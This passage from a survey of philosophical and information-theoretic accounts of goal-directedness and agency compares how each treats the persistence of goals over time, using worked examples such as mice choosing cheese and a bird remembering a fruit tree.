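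*Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests comparing the system with its default behaviour, which helps when the default is clear. Without its heater, the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature, so the difference shows what the thermostat does. It is less clear what to remove from the ball and bowl. If the default is a ball on a flat table, the bowl seems to steer the ball, and the ball and bowl look goal-directed again.

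### Value for something

Bedau thinks all such conditions are the wrong kind of test. On his view, the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl doesn't benefit anything. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl inside its body. The creature keeps its balance when the marble is at the bottom, so the marble's behaviour now benefits the creature and forms part of a goal-directed system.

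According to Bedau, something can benefit only if it has interests of its own. A plant has interests because water makes it better off. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to persist, but it has no interests. This requirement excludes the ball, but applying it requires a theory of which things have interests, and Bedau doesn't provide one.

If Bedau is right, measuring the information in the marble's trajectory alone could never show whether the system had a goal. The marble could move in exactly the same way inside the creature as in a bowl on a table. Its trajectory would then lose information about its starting point equally fast and carry the same number of bits about the bowl's position.

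## How do existing accounts of agency treat persistence over time?

On Bedau's view, a marble's behaviour has a goal if it benefits something, regardless of how long it lasts. Some other accounts make lasting dependence part of the definition of a goal or an agent. In others, it only follows from the definition or plays no part. The accounts also differ on what has to last.

### Keeping a goal until it is achieved or impossible

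Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, describe how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when it can drop that goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a compact version. An agent has a persistent goal p if:

- it believes that p is not true now
- it wants p to become true at some point
- it keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that its reason for wanting p no longer holds.

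The definition sets no minimum duration, so a taxi driver can be committed to reaching an address for ten minutes and a pilgrim to reaching a shrine for years. The last condition also covers subgoals. If a walker heads for a bridge only to reach a village, the goal of reaching the village is the reason for the commitment to reaching the bridge, and that commitment can end as soon as the goal of reaching the village ends.

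The definition deals well with failure. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) shows that an agent that knows its attempt has failed stays committed if it still thinks success is possible. It can then try again if it finds a plan.

The definition also helps explain teamwork. Suppose one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. If each had only an individual commitment, the second driver could recognise a street and turn off without a word, leaving the first to wonder what had happened. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment that lasts until both drivers believe, and know that they both believe, that the goal is achieved or impossible. A driver who alone finds out that the goal is achieved or impossible drops it but takes on a new goal of telling the other driver.

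Creel and colleagues discuss three problems that the computer scientist Munindar Singh found in the original theory:

- **Goals can come true without any action.** The theory assumes that nobody pursues a goal forever. An agent that never decides its goal is impossible must therefore come to believe that it is achieved, and if its beliefs about the goal are reliable, the goal must come true. Nothing in this argument requires the agent to do anything.
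- **Nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row.** An agent that has just rung an alarm can't have the goal of having just rung it, because it must believe that its goal is not yet true.
- **An agent can't work on several intentions at once** unless it knows in advance how it will fit their steps together.

Creel and colleagues solve the first problem by assuming that agents don't put off acting forever. They solve the second by linking each action to its own outcome, so a lumberjack's second chop is meant to make a deeper cut than the first. For the third, they add a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a complete plan.

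Another limitation is that the definition covers only goals the agent has not yet achieved. A healthy person who wants to stay healthy has no persistent goal in this sense.

The main difficulty for the definitional claim is that the definition already includes believing and wanting. Persistence separates an agent's commitments from its passing wishes, but we can use it this way only if we already know that something is an agent. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* similarly uses persistence to distinguish types of rational agent by how long their beliefs, goals and intentions last.

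### Returning to a course

*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) uses Nagel's two signs of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Persistence here means recovery from disturbances, so something can be persistent even if its whole pursuit of a goal takes a second.

Their "field theory" explains both signs by a field, a larger structure that surrounds a system and guides it. A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung leaves the pile in a straight line, so that other beetles can't steal the ball. Guided by polarised light in the sky, it keeps its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. Beetles fitted with shields that blocked their view of the sky could no longer find their way from the pile.

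This example supports the theory because it shows that a lasting course can depend on something outside the animal. But two beetles can leave the same pile in different directions under the same sky, so each must also keep some record of its own bearing. Babcock and McShea mention neurons whose activity matches "celestial snapshots", which might provide that record.

Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom, but they deny that it has any significant agency. In their account, agency requires the guiding field to be inside the system. A swimmer who leaves the shore to escape noisy children is acting, because a wish for quiet guides the movement, while a swimmer carried out by a rip current is not. Agency comes in degrees, depending on how many layers of guidance a system contains. Even a bacterium has some, because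 it controls its flagellum, the tail that propels it.

Persistence therefore helps to define goals in this theory, while agency depends on where the guidance comes from. The theory is weakest in its account of the internal field. The light above a beetle is easy to measure and block, but Babcock and McShea suggest only that a wish for quiet is "perhaps" a large-scale pattern of brain activity.

Critics also question whether guidance by fields is the right basis for goals. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) objects that field theory uses artefacts as its model for living things. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start instead from an organism's need to maintain itself. They describe goals as transient attractors, patterns that the organism's behaviour settles into for a time and that serve as means to self-maintenance. On this view, any one goal can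 be brief, although the organism has to last.

### Carrying information from past to future

The closest account to a definition by lasting dependence between past and future is about individuals rather than agents. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that individuals are aggregates that "propagate" information from their past into their future. An earlier version (2014) measures a system's autonomy by how well its past predicts its future, and applies the idea to the persistence of cells, organisms and personality types.

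The approach can also be used to find an individual's boundary, even without a skin or membrane to mark it. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies it to groups of species, and treats the total population of all other species as the group's environment. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. The approach also suits a cell, which replaces its molecules but keeps its organisation.

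Like any other measure of lasting information, this one can give a high score to a pebble, which is a problem if it is used as a test for agency. The 2014 version acknowledges that information theory gains generality but "forfeits mechanism", so a high score doesn't show whether the system maintains itself or is just hard to wear away.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) uses interventions to define separate individuals. It considers two exact copies of an object. Each determines the other, so the information they contain can't tell them apart, but disturbing one copy changes only that copy's future. The same test would separate two guards with identical instructions, but it isn't specific to agents, since it would also separate two identical pebbles.

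### Steering something far away

We can also define an agent as a system that steers something far from itself, if we measure distance in causal steps, as in the Telephone Theorem. This definition excludes trivial cases of steering, such as a rock that "wants" to do whatever it does, because a rock in the corner of a room has little effect on the rest of the room.

Distance might also help with the problem of defining an agent's boundary. Air molecules constantly strike a walker's skin, and it would be odd to count every collision as an observation or an action. Almost all these details are lost far from the walker. If we define actions and observations by the information that remains detectable at a distance, we don't have to decide exactly where the agent ends. We could draw a driver's boundary at the skin or at the outside of the car, and the effect on a distant town would be the same.

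This works only if someone has already chosen suitable variables and knows roughly which part of the world to look at. The theorem doesn't supply either, and it doesn't guarantee that the surviving information is a small summary. The approach may also miss clumsy agents, since a chimpanzee that tries and fails to influence something far away may leave no more trace there than a rock would.

A long-term goal implies short-term goals. If an agent wants a certain outcome next month, we can rate each of today's actions by how much it improves the chances of that outcome, and describe the agent as pursuing the highly rated ones. An agent can have short-term goals without long-term ones, though, since it may care only about today's actions.

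### Information that keeps a system going

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, defines a system's semantic information as the part of its correlation with its environment that causally helps it to continue existing. They identify this part by comparing the system with a version in which an intervention has scrambled the correlation, and checking how well each has survived after a time τ. They measure survival, or viability, by the negative entropy of the system's possible states, because a system that holds together occupies fewer states than one that has fallen apart.

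Suppose a bird remembers which of four trees has fruit, and will starve within a week if it flies to the wrong one. Suppose also that a living bird could be in any of 2¹⁰ equally likely states and a dead one in any of 2³⁰. With its memory intact, the bird survives and its entropy after a week is 10 bits. If the bird instead remembers a random tree, it survives a quarter of the time and the entropy is 25.8 bits. The memory is therefore worth 15.8 bits of viability after a week, but nothing after an hour, because no bird has had time to starve.

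The account gives the right result for rocks. A rock may share a great deal of information with its surroundings, but scrambling that information hardly affects how long the rock lasts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert conclude the same about hurricanes.

This account does worse with goals other than survival. A Pacific salmon uses information about its home river to swim upstream, spawns and then dies, so the information serves the fish's goal without keeping it alive. A correlation also needs to last only until the system uses it. The bird could forget the tree as soon as it arrived, and the memory would still have saved its life.

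### Explaining behaviour by a goal

Two further accounts treat something as goal-directed if a goal helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It uses model agents that pursue a given goal with varying reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better the best of these models predicts the real decisions than random guessing does.

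In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that can't affect whether the goal comes about.

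To see how MEG treats time, suppose three mice each face this choice ten times. We can calculate MEG for the fixed goal of getting as much cheese as possible, or for whichever goal defined on the ten outcomes fits best:

| Mouse's choices | MEG for cheese | MEG for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Towards it five times, then away five times | 0 | 6.93 |
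| Towards and away in turn | 0 | 6.93 |

In each column, the mouse that changed once gets the same score as the one that changed every time. The scores would also be the same whether the choices were a second or a year apart. Adding idle steps between them, with only one possible action, would change nothing, because predicting that action adds nothing to the score. But recording more real decisions can raise the score, since each one raises the maximum.

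MEG's one result about time is that a system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's, if today's decisions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we therefore don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of a goal. But evidence from tomorrow's state can't show whether the system cares about anything after tomorrow.

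Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness like MEG can be objective. In one example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so its behavior looks the same whether it is seeking the black hole or wandering at random. A score of zero seems reasonable in this case, since MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal and accept that a system can have a goal without showing it.

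Their objection about how finely to define a goal is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese now but not tomorrow, and the same run through a maze can fit all three. To find out how long a goal lasts, an investigator has to choose one of these descriptions first, and the answer may depend on the choice.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues start with even odds that a system is an agent pursuing a goal or a device reacting to its inputs. When a triangle in their grid ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by nearly 300 million to 1. When another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds favoured an agent by about 98,000 to 1. A lasting pattern can therefore be evidence against agency if a simple reaction explains it.

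Under this account, a system can also be an agent if it stores nothing from one moment to the next. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its settings would.

When the account allows goals to change, its switching prior does distinguish the last two mice. If they have only two possible goals, the single change has a probability of 1/50 and the nine changes about 1 in 3.6 million. Yet even this prior is insensitive to duration. The probability that a mouse keeps its goal between the fifth and sixth choices is 5/6 when they are consecutive steps. If 99 idle steps come before every choice, these two choices fall at steps 500 and 600, and the probability is 500/600, which is still 5/6.

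The account has a weakness if the possible devices include every computer program. One of those programs contains a planner and behaves exactly like the agent. Its description is only a fixed amount longer than the agent's, so there is a limit to how strongly any record, however long, can favour the agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long computations, which greatly weakens this effect.

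### Stored goals and intentional action

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* places systems on a continuum from simple dynamical systems to organisms and current AI. Its criterion is whether a mechanism stores and stabilises goal information. The guard with three repaired copies of the instructions clearly meets this criterion, unlike the wheeled toy that steers towards a lamp. AlphaGo's policy network is harder to place. It keeps no record of a goal during a game, but its training has left fixed settings that make it play to win. The paper proposes a research programme to measure, locate and control such goal representations. Researchers would have to decide whether settings like AlphaGo's count as a stored goal.

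Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, use only observable behaviour. They identify intentional action by five measurements:

- **Conflict.** The surroundings leave the next action uncertain.
- **Control.** The agent acts as it does despite cues that make the action less likely.
- **Memory.** Past actions carry information about the next one.
- **Endogeny.** No single event in the surroundings predicts the next action.
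- **Complexity.** Events in the surroundings predict the action when taken together.

The example given for control is someone who sees a banknote on the ground on the way to work. Suppose people on this route keep walking 95% of the time overall, but only 50% when they see a banknote. For a person who sees one and walks on, the measure is log₂(0.50/0.95), or −0.93 bits. The value is negative because people who see a banknote are less likely to keep walking, but this person kept walking.

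No single measurement is enough. For example, an agent that throws a die has a lot of conflict but no memory. Pandžić and colleagues expect agents that plan with a model of their world to score higher on memory than agents that only react, but they have not yet tested any of these predictions.

Memory is their main evidence that an action has a goal, so it is the measure closest to the persistence claim. It therefore has the same problem with goals that never vary. For the guards with permanent instructions who make mistakes 10% of the time, the memory score is zero in any one guard's record, but in the pooled records it approaches 0.53 bits as the records get longer.

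### What a definition by dependence over time would add

The accounts give lasting dependence very different roles:

| Account | What has to last | Role of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | A wish, until a stated condition ends it | Part of the definition of commitment |
| Field theory | The tendency to return to a course | Part of the definition of goals, but not of agency |
| Individuality | Information about the past | The core of the definition |
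| Steering at a distance | The effects of an action | A consequence of the distance |
| Semantic information | The system, for a time τ | Part of the test |
| MEG | Nothing | Absent |
| Agents and devices | Nothing, though goals rarely change | An optional assumption |
| Stored goals | Goal information in a mechanism | Part of the definition |
| Intentional action | Information in past actions | One of five parts |

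None of these accounts produces a curve showing how much information about a goal remains after each time lag. With such a curve, we could distinguish the mouse that changed once from the mouse that changed every time, given enough mice of each kind with different starting goals. We could also compare a goal that lasts for minutes with one that lasts for years, without a theory of what the agent believes.

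However, the curve would have to be combined with parts of the other accounts to define agency. The definition would need a way to decide which variables belong to the agent. The search for individuals offers one method, but Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general solution. The definition would also need a set of possible goals, as MEG does, and interventions like those of Kolchinsky and Wolpert to show that the lasting information has an effect.

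An account of persistent goals as slowly decaying information would also need Cohen and Levesque's stopping conditions. Suppose one walker travels between two villages, reaching one every 1,000 steps on average and then setting off for the other. A second walker forgets the destination on the way and turns towards the other village, also once every 1,000 steps on average. For both walkers, information about the original destination falls from 1 bit to 0.013 bits after 1,000 steps, although the first walker never abandons a goal. If we compare only moments with no arrival between them, the information stays at 1 bit for the first walker but still falls for the second. However, Cohen and Levesque's condition is that the agent believes it has arrived. If a walker stopped at the wrong village by mistake, an investigator would have to know what the walker believed before deciding whether the goal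 had ended or been forgotten.
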